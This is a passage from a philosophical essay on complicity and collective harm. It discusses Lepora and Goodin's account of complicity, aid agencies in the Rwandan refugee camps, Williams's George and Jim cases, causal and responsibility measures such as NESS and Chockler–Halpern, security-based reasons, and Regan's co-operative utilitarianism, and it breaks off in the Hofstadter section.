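**Responsibility** depends on whether she acted voluntarily, and on whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that the other person's act was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, she is not to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but blameless. Lepora and Goodin also use this factor to explain how a helper can be more to blame than the person who does the deed. If a man kills a woman because someone has threatened to kill his wife, the killing is worse than the threat, but the person who made the threat is more to blame.

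**Badness** is how bad the main wrong is, and **shared purpose** is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants. **Contribution** depends partly on whether the helper planned the wrong or only went along with it, whether her act can be reversed, and how close her act is to the wrong in the chain of causes. Lepora and Goodin hold the helper less responsible when many choices and accidents still have to happen before the wrong occurs.

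Suppose the technician scores 1 for responsibility and 0.2 for contribution, and the torture scores 10 for badness. If she hates the regime, her blame comes to 2. If she admires it and scores 3 for shared purpose, her blame comes to 5. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate what her opposition does on this view. It spares her the extra blame for wanting the torture and leaves the blame for helping with it untouched. (The formula is only a rough guide. Read literally, sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects what the purpose is.)

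The most important part of contribution is how essential the act is. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to a sniper makes an essential contribution if the sniper couldn't have killed anyone without it. A second sniper, who waits in case the first one misses, is potentially essential, because the killing could come to depend on him. This covers many people who say that someone else would have done it anyway. The clerk who posts the eviction notice is at least potentially essential, since the colleague who would have posted it instead might have gone home ill. Lepora and Goodin don't count an act as a contribution if it couldn't have mattered to the wrong under any circumstances.

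### Aid workers in the Rwandan camps

In 1994, the organisers of the genocide against Rwanda's Tutsi fled the country and took hundreds of thousands of people with them. According to MSF's *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2026), some went under threat, many because they believed official propaganda, and others because they feared reprisals. In July, MSF and other organisations rushed to fight a cholera epidemic among the refugees in Zaire.

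The defeated Rwandan army soon controlled the camps. Lepora and Goodin describe how it diverted aid, trained recruits, killed opponents and used the refugees as human shields. The United Nations refugee agency asked for lists of people who needed food, and militia leaders drew them up. When the agency hired 300 people to improve security, it let the camp leaders choose them.

The army's commanders were co-principals in this abuse, and the government of Zaire, which had let them bring heavy weapons across the border, was a collaborator. The aid organisations are harder to classify. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people", and Lepora and Goodin call this connivance. But they think the word is too mild for the organisations as a whole, which could clearly see where the aid was going. They conclude that the organisations were complicit in the plain sense that they knowingly contributed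 to someone else's wrong.

| Factor | The aid organisations |
|---|---|
| **Badness** | The use of civilians as human shields is a war crime |
| **Responsibility** | They could have left, and they knew, or should have known, that the army was diverting aid |
| **Contribution** | It was essential that whoever set up the camps didn't separate soldiers from civilians, which soon became impossible to do. Food and water during the epidemic were only potentially essential |
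| **Shared purpose** | None |

Lepora and Goodin nevertheless think that the organisations were right to provide medical and logistical help at the height of the epidemic. Leaving would also have been wrong in one way, because it would have meant abandoning people in extreme distress. When every option is wrong in some way, they say, people should choose by the consequences, so organisations should refuse to help when the abuse they support outweighs the good they do. MSF's sections disagreed about when that point had come. The French section left in November 1994, while others stayed into 1995.

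An act can therefore be complicit and still be the best choice. Lepora and Goodin prefer this description to the claim that aid workers do nothing wrong because their intentions are pure. In their view, a lesser evil is still an evil. Slim says they deliberately set a low threshold for complicity so that people will realise early that they have "a case to answer". If an organisation had asked itself in the first week whether it was complicit, it might have insisted on keeping soldiers out of the camps.

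He also warns that some readers will find the approach too consequentialist. If the balance of good and harm decides whether an organisation should stay, it isn't obvious what complicity adds to the decision. Complicity does affect how the organisation should behave if it stays, because it then has to justify itself and keep looking for ways to contribute less to the harm. Someone who thought that saving lives had settled the matter wouldn't think to do either.

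### George and Jim

Bernard Williams thought that who does the harm should matter more than this in the decision itself. He argued for this with two cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. One is about George, the chemist who could take a job researching chemical weapons. In Williams's version, George has small children, and his wife has to work, which puts the family under great strain. The older chemist who tells him about the job doesn't much like chemical warfare either, but points out that George's refusal won't make the laboratory go away.

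In the other case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a small South American town and finds twenty Indigenous people tied up against a wall. A captain is about to have them shot as a warning to protesters. In honour of his guest, the captain offers Jim the privilege of shooting one of them, after which the others will go free. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners beg Jim to accept.

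Utilitarians say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought they were probably right about Jim, but he objected to how obvious they made the answer look. The course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explain that he thought utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what other people do. For a utilitarian, a death that Jim fails to prevent counts against him just as much as a death he causes. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If Jim refuses, it is Pedro who kills the twenty, and it would be misleading to say that Jim killed them through Pedro.

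Williams's other objection concerns integrity, by which he meant acting on the commitments that one's life is about, such as George's opposition to chemical weapons. He thought it absurd to expect someone to drop such a commitment whenever other people's plans change the result of a utilitarian calculation.

These two objections have different implications for people who oppose a harm. Special responsibility applies to everyone, so the enthusiast who replaces George is responsible for his own research too. But only someone with George's convictions can appeal to integrity, so the integrity objection is the first view so far on which opposing a harm gives a person an extra reason not to join in. It also implies, awkwardly, that the chemist with the fewest scruples has the least reason to refuse.

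Jim's case also shows that special responsibility has limits, because saving nineteen lives is enough to outweigh it. Williams doesn't say whether saving two would be enough. It's also unclear how to compare the nineteen lives Jim could save with whatever George could achieve by working slowly.

MacAskill, who thinks it can be better to take a harmful job and donate the salary, accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but replies that most graduates aren't like George. Many have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and some haven't formed any deep commitments yet. Others have commitments that rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner might hate the idea of working for an oil company because she cares about the people climate change will harm. If she could help them more by taking the job and donating, MacAskill says, integrity requires her to revise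 her attitude to the job. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for his family's firm but used the money to support Marx. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing would have.

MacAskill's reply works for people who object only to results. But a doctor may refuse to assist at an execution because she objects to taking part, even though she knows it will go ahead without her. George could oppose chemical weapons for either kind of reason. If he only wants there to be fewer of them, MacAskill's reply applies to him, and he should take the job and work slowly.

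Engels is also a poor model for someone who keeps the salary. MacAskill acknowledges that even donors might burn out or gradually come to think like their colleagues, and stop giving. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or even sign a legally binding deed. But someone who needs a deed to guard against her job's influence has some reason to be wary of the job.

### Clean hands

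If George refuses, the research will go faster, so his critics can accuse him of putting his own clean hands before other people's welfare. Williams answered this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He argued that it is fair if George refuses because he can't bear to be the kind of man who makes gas, since he is then thinking about himself, but not if he refuses because of what the gas does to people. Williams held that a person of integrity normally acts on the things he cares about, rather than aiming at integrity itself.

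This answer defends George's motives, but it doesn't show that he is right to refuse. He could be sincerely horrified by the gas even if his refusal means that more of it gets made.

The charge is most serious when refusing would harm other people. If Jim refused to shoot, nineteen more people would die, and if aid workers had stayed away during the epidemic, refugees would have died of cholera. But when the clerk refuses to post the eviction notice and her colleague posts it after lunch, the tenants are no worse off. Only the clerk herself might suffer for her refusal, so the most her critics can say is that it was pointless.

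### A quarter in the vending machine

Nefsky thinks pointlessness is a serious problem for any view that relies on participation alone. Her argument against Kutz uses Parfit's altruists, each of whom can pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. One of them asks why she should bother, since her pint won't make a difference. If we tell her to do her part in relieving the men's thirst, she will reply that she can't see how pouring in her water relieves it, which was her original question. We could say instead that doing her part means expressing solidarity with the men, but she could do that without giving any water, for example by holding up a banner.

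In 2020, Wieland and van Oeveren tried to avoid this dilemma by leaving intentions out of their account. They build on Kagan's distinction between the outcome people care about and the underlying dimension that drives it, such as the amount of water in the cart. Someone participates in causing an outcome if her act adds to the underlying dimension and enough other people add to it too. She has a reason to participate in groups that benefit others and a reason not to participate in groups that harm them. On this account, a driver participates in climate change simply because her car emits carbon dioxide. That is an advantage over Kutz's principle, which doesn't easily apply to drivers because they share no joint project.

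Nefsky replies with a case in which an addition is plainly useless. Three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars. With the quarter there is $15.25 in the machine, which still buys three bars, and the quarter wouldn't buy an extra bar if either of the others kept their money. But it does add to the money in the machine, so on Wieland and van Oeveren's account the third walker has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky finds this implausible. (Lepora and Goodin would presumably agree, since the quarter can't matter however things go.)

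In another of her cases, a villain is flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A bystander jumps in to save him, and her body raises the water imperceptibly. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, she joined in the drowning and had some reason to stay on the bank, although they can say that she had a stronger reason to save him.

Their account also doesn't explain why the altruist should give a whole pint. A single drop would add to the water in the cart and make her a participant. If a pint is useless, giving a drop is no worse than giving a pint. But if everyone gave only a drop, the men would stay thirsty. Nefsky concludes that participation can't explain why people should contribute unless their contributions can help change the outcome.

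This explains convincingly why people should help, but less convincingly why they should stay out of a harm. The bystander in the canal isn't trying to drown anyone, so on Kutz's view she isn't a participant. The reluctant torturer, however, does intend to do the job the regime has given her. Someone can think this intention counts against pressing the button without thinking there is any reason to put a useless quarter in a machine.

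### Harms that will happen anyway

Nefsky accommodates this thought by separating two problems. In what she calls open cases, the outcome still depends on what people do, whereas in closed cases it is already settled. Climate change is open because large cuts in emissions would still prevent a great deal of harm. It would be closed if no cuts could help any more. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, a driver has the same reason to stay at home in both situations, but Nefsky thinks there must be more reason when the harm is still avoidable. Wieland later revised the account so that the reason gets stronger as the harm becomes more certain, which makes it strongest when the harm can no longer be prevented.

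George's case is closed, since someone else will do the research if he doesn't. The case of a man who shoots someone whom another gunman is certain to kill at the same moment is also closed. Nefsky thinks that closed cases like these may need a different explanation from open ones, and she doesn't rule out participation as that explanation. She even feels that there is some reason not to turn up the torturers' dial when the full harm is inevitable.

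In closed cases, participation explains something that expected differences can't. Someone who counts only expected differences has to say that the eviction gives the clerk no reason to refuse, and that the death gives a member of a firing squad no reason to refuse if he knows the others will fire. Parfit could only ask about the men's motives there. Kutz can say that each man in the squad joins in a killing, and Williams can say that each is specially responsible for his own shot. Kutz can also explain why an airman should feel something about Dresden that a man in Iowa needn't.

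Neither explanation determines how strong the reason is. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson points out that almost everything we buy has travelled in vehicles that burn oil, and that oil companies routinely violate people's rights. If any involvement in such wrongs gave us a strong reason not to buy something, we could hardly buy anything. If it gives us only a weak reason, a salary or even a cheap shirt may outweigh it. Budolfson suggests that the strength of the reason depends on how essential the harm is to the act. Vegetables could reach a shop without anyone violating anyone's rights, whereas a chemical weapons laboratory can't do its work without developing the weapons. On this view, the torturer and George have a much stronger reason not to take part than the Sunday driver, whose car could run on something else.

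A reason not to take part is also easy to satisfy without helping the victims. If the reluctant torturer resigns, she no longer takes part, but each victim still gets 999 turns of the switch instead of a thousand. Kutz's principle does not require her to talk to the colleague at the next machine before she leaves, though Young's forward-looking responsibility would.

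## The view that one can contribute without making a difference

The reluctant torturer may believe that the victims will suffer just as much if she resigns. Some philosophers accept this but still think her resignation could do something for the victims. They deny premise 2 of the inefficacy argument because they think an act can be part of what causes an outcome even when the outcome doesn't depend on it.

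### Causes that nobody needed

Lawyers traditionally ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This test fails in Parfit's case of two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment. He would have died from either shot alone, so the test implies that neither gunman killed him.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short. Most scholars think this improves on the classic account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*. The test has three steps:

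1. Find a set of things that actually happened and that together were enough for the outcome.
2. Take the act out of the set.
3. If what remains is no longer enough, the act was a cause.

An act has to pass the test for only one such set. Each gunman's shot passes because his bullet was enough to kill the man, and the rest of its set would not have killed him without it.

Suppose a hundred people vote, 51 votes are enough to win, and Jones beats Smith by 60 to 40. I voted for Jones, who would have won without my vote. But my vote and any fifty of the other 59 votes for Jones are enough to win, and those fifty alone are not. So my vote was a cause of Jones's victory, and so was every other vote for Jones.

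The NESS test helps with a problem in Sinnott-Armstrong's defence of the Sunday drive. He had to appeal to intention and unusualness to explain why the sixth person pushing the car towards the cliff is a cause of the passenger's death. Under the NESS test, the sixth person is a cause because he and any two of the others make a sufficient set of three. The same is true of someone who pushes only for the exercise. Gunnemyr (2021) uses a related account of causation in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* and concludes that a single drive is one of the many causes of climate change.

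The test doesn't count every act as a cause. In Nefsky's vending machine example, no combination of the money in the machine is enough to buy a granola bar with the third walker's quarter but too little without it. By this test, the quarter therefore caused nothing, although on Wieland and van Oeveren's account the walker had a reason to put it in.

### One sixth of a victory

The NESS test can't distinguish a voter in a landslide from a voter in a close race, since both are causes. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that can:

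degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act pivotal. If the act wasn't a cause, the degree is zero.

- In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already pivotal, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.
- In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote became pivotal, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.
- In a 1001–0 vote, k is 500 and the degree is 1/501.

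These degrees aren't shares of the victory, since they don't add up to 1. They total 11/6 for the eleven voters in the unanimous election and 6 for the six voters in the close one. So nobody can use them to divide up the credit, as Parfit's fifth rescuer did when she mistakenly claimed to have saved twenty of the hundred miners.

Suppose that severe pain takes at least 900 turns of the switch. A hundred of the reluctant torturer's colleagues would have to stay at home before her turn of the switch became pivotal, so her degree of responsibility for the severe pain is 1/101.

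### A rock in reserve

Chockler and Halpern test their measure on a case of pre-emption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which changes to the case we are willing to imagine.

We could hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. Then if Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was pivotal and her degree is 1. But this means imagining that Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to imagine instead that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree is 1/2.

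The clerk who posts the eviction notice is in Suzy's position. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if we hold fixed that her colleague posted nothing, and 1/2 if we have to imagine him unwilling. With nine willing colleagues, the lower figure would fall to 1/10. On that way of calculating, a letting agency could reduce each clerk's responsibility by hiring more people who don't mind posting cruel notices, which is hard to accept. American tort law avoids this result because, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, it doesn't usually reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury.

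They admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, because the measure leaves out a good deal that people care about. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, even though each of them could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way.

The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the case of someone with a single vote who is on the same side as someone with a thousand. If the larger voter could have split the thousand evenly, that one change would make the single vote pivotal, so its owner has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each contribution a weight. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load would have brought it down, their degrees become 9/10 and 1/10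 instead of 1/2 each. (In their own version the porch can hold 999 pounds. Both loads are then necessary, so by their definition both degrees should be 1, not the 1/2 they report, and the weights don't change that.)

The measure also does not take account of intentions or alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say there is no question that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly would require knowing what else he could have done. On this measure, the reluctant torturer has the same degree of responsibility as a colleague who enjoys the work.

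### What the marksman knew

Their measure of blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given her beliefs before she acted. If a doctor has no idea that a drug is dangerous and gives it to a patient, who dies from it, the doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of 0. A lawyer might reply that the doctor should have known, and calculate the blame from the beliefs a competent doctor would have had.

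In Chockler and Halpern's main example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. We can compare them with a squad in which all ten rifles are loaded, every bullet is fatal, and everyone knows it:

| | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Expected difference from holding fire |
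|---|---|---|---|
| **One live bullet** | 1 for one man, 0 for the rest | 1/10 each | 1/10 of a life |
| **Ten live bullets** | 1/10 each | 1/10 each | 0 |

The two squads have the same degree of blame, although only a man in the squad with one live bullet has any chance of saving the prisoner by holding his fire. So the degree of blame isn't the same as the expected difference a man makes. But it doesn't follow that a man in the fully loaded squad has a reason to hold his fire. He can agree that he would be one of ten causes of the death and still ask what good it would do for there to be nine instead.

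### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky tries to answer this kind of question in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). She thinks ordinary people already believe that one can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Before the 2016 election, she wrote that many of Hillary Clinton's supporters would vote because they thought it would help get Clinton elected, even though they didn't expect one ballot to decide the result. She thinks they were right to see voting as a way of helping.

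She doesn't think that every cause helps. Andrea Asker illustrates the difference between causing and helping in *The Problem of Collective Impact: Why Helping Doesn't Do the Trick* (2023). Passengers save a ship that is taking on water by scooping the water out with buckets. If they had failed, infallible pumps would have started just in time. Each bucketful was part of what saved the ship, but none of the passengers helped to save it, because it was never going to sink.

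On Nefsky's account, an act that could be part of the cause of an outcome could also help to bring it about if two things are true when the person acts:

1. It is possible that the outcome will occur, at least partly because enough people act in this way.
2. It is possible that the outcome will not occur, at least partly because too few people do.

The altruists with their pints of water meet both conditions as long as it is still uncertain whether the thirsty men will get enough. Each altruist then has a reason to pour, even if no single pint changes how anyone feels. They lose that reason once the result is settled. Someone who feeds a parking meter past six o'clock, when parking is free after six, isn't helping herself avoid a ticket, even if the police leave her alone because the meter shows a later time.

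Nefsky agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that no particular Sunday drive is wrong, but she thinks that people have to refrain from driving enough of the time. This helps with the problem of Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green, whose drives emit the same amount of carbon dioxide. Ms. Green already refrains from a great deal and can go hiking with a clear conscience, but Ms. Lavish hardly refrains from anything. On Nefsky's view, we should compare how much they refrain overall rather than look at a single drive.

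Her account is harder to apply to the reluctant torturer, who knows that all 999 colleagues will press their buttons. Nothing prevents the colleagues from staying at home, so in one sense it is still possible that the victims will be spared. But if "possible" means that there is a real chance, the outcome is as settled as it is in the parking meter case.

### Pints from machines

Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives too much weight to who the other contributors are. In one case, there is only one altruist, and the other 9,999 pints are in a machine that will release all of them or none. She has the same reasons for optimism as before, but adding her pint now seems pointless. Nefsky's conditions imply that she should add it anyway if they are about too little water, but not if they are about too few *acts* of adding water, because a machine doesn't act.

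That reply causes trouble in his next case, where 9,999 machines replace the other altruists, and each is as likely to release a pint as the person it replaced. Her pint would do exactly what it did before, and the odds would be the same, yet the reply implies that she would no longer have any reason to add it, even if everyone else on earth were dying of thirst in the desert.

Fanciullo then replaces the machines with selfish people on a slippery floor, who don't intend to give any water but may well fall and fling it into the cart. Flinging water is an act, so the reason to contribute returns. He thinks this pattern of results is wrong. He suggests that if it matters who or what the others are, it is because altruists may be willing to contribute if enough others are, unlike selfish people and machines.

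Someone who counts only expected differences avoids this problem, because a pint of water gives each man one more drop whether the rest of the water comes from altruists, machines or accidents. They only need to decide how much a drop is worth.

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) give a different counterexample in *Reasons for action*. On a game show, you and Sally stand on opposite sides of a wall. If you both raise your hands, or both keep them down, you each win a million dollars. Otherwise you get nothing. Sally raises her hand. On Nefsky's account, you had some reason to keep yours down, because Sally might have kept hers down too, and then you would have helped to win the money. But since Sally raised her hand, keeping yours down would have cost each of you a million dollars.

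### Two buttons in a power station

Gunnemyr and Touborg propose that an act can make an outcome more or less secure without changing whether it happens. Suppose you and Suzy are engineers at a nuclear power station. You both notice the same fault and press separate buttons at the same moment, and either button alone would have shut the reactor down safely. A disaster would have required both of you to act differently. If you hadn't pressed your button, it would have required only Suzy to act differently. So by pressing it, you made the safe shutdown more secure.

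Their official definition compares possible worlds by how similar they are, but in cases like these it amounts to counting choices. An outcome that happens is more secure the more people would have had to choose differently to prevent it. An outcome that doesn't happen is closer to happening the fewer people would have had to choose differently to bring it about. You have a reason to do one thing rather than another if it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure.

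The game show is no longer a problem. Since Sally raises her hand, keeping yours down would make you miss a prize you would otherwise win, so you have no reason to keep it down.

The case of the thirsty men also fits this account. Suppose 6,000 altruists have poured in their pints, and it takes 9,000 pints to relieve the men fully. If you keep your pint, 3,000 more people have to act differently to reach that point, and if you pour it in, 2,999 do. There may be no exact number at which the men are fully relieved. In that case, Gunnemyr and Touborg say, pouring in a pint is like flying towards a cloud, because you get closer even if nobody can say where the cloud begins. So they don't have to decide whether Kagan or Nefsky is right about triggering acts.

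This account can also give the clerk a reason to refuse to post the notice. If she posts it, both she and her colleague would have had to choose differently for the tenants to keep their home. If she refuses and her colleague posts it, only he would have had to choose differently. This reason concerns what happens to the tenants, so a critic can't accuse her of caring only about her own innocence.

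### A step closer to nothing

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has a reason to refrain from a contribution that changes nothing for the victims. The tenants, for example, would be evicted whether or not any one person contributed. We can call the contribution a cause, a help or a threat to somebody's security, but if the victims would suffer just as much without it, it is hard to see why the label should matter to them.

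Gunnemyr replies that the inefficacy argument is ambiguous. If it means that my act makes no difference at all, it is false, because my act changes how secure the outcome is. If it means that the outcome will happen whether or not I act, it may be true, but an act can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, and I can have a reason not to do something that brings a bad outcome closer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that causes must be necessary for their effects. But someone who says "it won't make a difference" usually means a difference to the people who suffer, and she can accept Gunnemyr's account of causation without changing her mind.

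We normally value security. A climber on one rope has good reason to add a second because the first might snap, and a small chance of preventing a fall is an expected difference. If she were certain that the first rope would hold, the second would only add weight. It isn't clear that security has any value beyond the chance that it will be needed.

Gunnemyr and Touborg rely instead on a principle about groups. If people end up with a worse outcome than they could have had, at least one of them must have failed to do something she had reason to do. If they are all in the same position, all of them must have failed. Without this principle, a group could bring about a disaster that every member wanted to avoid without any of them ignoring a reason to act. Gunnemyr and Touborg say the opposite view is appealing because people often treat the choices of others as fixed. If you assume that Suzy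 will press her button, you have no reason to press yours. But Suzy could reason the same way about you, and if you both do, neither of you will stop the disaster.

That answer is strongest when the others are undecided, as the ten chemists may be. It is weaker for the reluctant torturer, who knows that her colleagues will turn up.

Even someone who accepts the reply needs to know how strong the reason is, a question Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside. The strength matters in the stag hunt. Their account gives Ann a reason to switch to stag when she and Ben are both hunting hare, because catching the deer would then need only one more change, but also a reason not to switch, because she would go hungry. Asker makes a related complaint about Nefsky, who objects to expected-difference views partly because the reasons they supply can be so weak that a little pleasure or convenience outweighs them.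 Asker argues that helping doesn't reliably supply strong enough reasons either, so Nefsky's account fails by her own standards.

The causal part of the view may be more useful for deciding afterwards what people are accountable for. According to Gunnemyr, someone is blameworthy for an outcome if and only if her poor quality of will was a cause of it. The reluctant torturer hates what happens to the victims, but if she presses her button because she cares too little about them and too much about her salary, that lack of concern is one of the causes of their pain. On this account, she can be to blame for the pain itself, even though the victims would have felt it without her.

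### Three boats on a lake

Gunnemyr and Touborg's example of a polluted lake shows how their view differs from the view that only the expected difference counts. You, Vanessa and Walter each have a boat to paint. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use cheap toxic paint, and otherwise it will survive.

Suppose non-toxic paint costs you €100 more and the lake is worth €10,000 to the people around it. Your choice makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two uses toxic paint. If each does so independently with probability p, the chance of that is 2p(1 − p).

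| Chance that each of the others uses toxic paint | Chance that your paint is pivotal | Expected benefit of non-toxic paint |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | €5,000 |
| **90%** | 18% | €1,800 |
| **99%** | 2% | €198 |
| **99.9%** | 0.2% | €20 |
| **100%** | 0 | €0 |

On the expected-difference view, you should pay the extra €100 in the first three rows. In the fourth you have a reason to pay it, but not a strong enough one, and in the last you have no reason. If both your neighbours in fact use toxic paint, Gunnemyr and Touborg think you have a reason in every row, even the last, because if you pay, only one more person would have to choose differently to save the lake, instead of two.

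Frank Hindriks objects to this kind of verdict. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that a principle of obligation based on security is too flexible, and that it goes wrong when other people are robustly unwilling to change. If nothing would persuade Vanessa and Walter, your clean boat looks like a waste of €100. Gunnemyr and Touborg answer that if all three of you are equally stubborn, each could use the other two as an excuse, and the lake would die without anyone having had a reason to save it.

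Once the others have painted their boats, they can no longer choose differently, so on both Gunnemyr and Touborg's account and the expected-difference view, the lake gives you no reason to buy the expensive paint. For the two views to differ on whether you have any reason, your neighbours must still be able to change their minds, and you must be certain that they won't. If there is any chance that €100 would change Vanessa's mind, you could offer to pay for her paint as well as your own, and two clean boats would be enough to save the lake.

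## The view that one should play one's part in the best collective plan

If the three boat owners could decide together, they would use clean paint on at least two of the boats. Some philosophers and economists think each owner should reason as if they could, first asking what they should all do and then doing her part. The view is most appealing when everyone wants the same outcome but they still end up with a worse one.

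### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, the philosopher Regan (1980) imagined two people, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button that he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the world as a whole, so both men want the highest one.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
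| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so he did the best he could, given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Two perfectly benevolent people have each acted rightly by the consequentialist standard, yet the world is 4 units worse than it could have been. They are in a local optimum, and selfishness isn't the cause, since neither gains anything by leaving his button alone. It shouldn't console them that each did his best. As Hayward (2023) points out in *Doing Our “Best”?*, someone who wants the world to be better doesn't especially want to be the one who improves it.

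If both push, each has again done the best he could. Regan concludes that when everyone does what consequentialism requires of them individually, the best outcome is always possible but not guaranteed. Chappell thought it would be embarrassing for a theory if everyone followed it correctly and the result was bad by its own standard, and this seems to be such a case. Regan thought the same problem arises when people pay taxes, save scarce resources or keep agreements. Even a promise to push wouldn't remove the problem, because if both men break it, each can say that being the only one to keep it would have made things worse.

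### The obvious choice

Most people who see the table will say that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational, well-meaning people who know the facts, and know this about each other, will act as if they had planned together. Regan didn't doubt that they would, but he pointed out that Mackie's argument never uses the consequentialist principle, which requires Whiff not to push if Poof doesn't, whatever Poof's reason.

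Parfit thought this was a problem only for theorists. In practice, people have to act on what they have reason to expect. If Whiff thinks there is a chance p that Poof will push, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing 6(1 − p), so he should push if p is above 37.5 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would be enough, and on Parfit's view Whiff can expect a higher one, since the best outcome is the obvious one to coordinate on.

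The obvious plan isn't always the best one, though. Parfit describes a rescue in which two people save nine lives if both choose A, ten if both choose B, ten if both choose C, and nobody if their choices differ. He thinks they should both choose A if they can't communicate, because saving nine is the only good outcome that stands out from the others.

Parfit thought consequentialists could answer Regan just by adding that when neither man pushes, the two together act wrongly, even though each acts rightly. He saw no contradiction in this, since people who are each weak can be strong together. The addition describes what went wrong but doesn't help either man decide what to do, and Parfit didn't think it had to.

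His practical answer works well for people facing the problem for the first time. But suppose Whiff and Poof have sat at their buttons every day for ten years and neither has ever pushed. Whiff now has good evidence that Poof won't push today. If he puts the chance at 5 per cent, pushing has an expected value of 0.5 and not pushing 5.7. Many real local optima are probably like this, because people have settled into them long before anyone notices them.

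### Finding out who will cooperate

Regan's own remedy was a theory he called co-operative utilitarianism. It requires each person to do five things:

1. Be willing to do her part in the best joint plan with anyone else who is willing.
2. Find out who else is willing, understands the situation, and has correctly identified the others who are willing.
3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond.
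4. Work out the best plan for the willing people, given how the rest behave.
5. Do her part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps correctly, each finds that the other is willing to cooperate, and they both push. If Poof is selfish and isn't going to push, Whiff finds that he is in a group of one, and the best plan for that group is not to push. The outcome is then worth 6, but only Poof is at fault.

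Regan calls a theory adaptable if the people who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it judges only people's acts. Such a theory would have to approve of either Whiff or Poof not pushing when the other doesn't push, so both would comply with it when neither pushes. Co-operative utilitarianism also judges how people reach their decisions. If Whiff and Poof don't push because neither tried to find out whether the other was willing to push, they haven't followed it.

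The second step looks circular, because whether Whiff should count Poof as willing depends partly on whether Poof has counted Whiff. In a simple version of the theory, two willing people could each count the other out, and each would then be right about the other. Regan's full version therefore has everyone start by counting everyone else in. They remove people only if they prove unwilling, misinformed or mistaken about the others, and they keep checking until everyone left is ready to stop. He admits that the theory doesn't fully explain how they all stop at the same point.

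Nobody could carry out this procedure in a large group, and Regan didn't expect anyone to. As a shortcut, he recommends being ready to cooperate, estimating how many others are too, and acting on the best plan for that number. Even with the shortcut, the reluctant torturer has to find out whether all 999 colleagues are indifferent instead of assuming it. A bare calculation of expected differences wouldn't require this of her.

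### What if everyone did that?

Other consequentialists leave out the inquiry. Some universalise, by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same thing. Rule consequentialists ask which set of rules would have the best results if everyone followed it, and then follow those rules. Either method leads Whiff and Poof to push without having to predict each other's choice.

Universalising works less well when the best plan gives people different parts. In another of Regan's cases, the outcome is worth 3 if both men push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. If they have to do the same thing, they do best by both pushing, for a value of 3. If each instead tosses a weighted coin that gives him an 80 per cent chance of pushing, the expected value rises to 3.2. But the best plan is for exactly one of them to push. The ordinary consequentialist principle handles this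 case better, because both men comply with it only when exactly one pushes. Rule consequentialists can avoid the problem with a rule that assigns roles, such as that the older man pushes, as long as both men know the rule.

### Twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) tried to show that even self-interested people should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote to twenty friends about a version with money. If two players both cooperate they get $3 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, he gets $5 and the other gets nothing. The argument for cooperating goes roughly like this:

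1. The other player is in the same position as I am and reasons as well as I do.
2. So whatever I conclude, the other player will conclude too.
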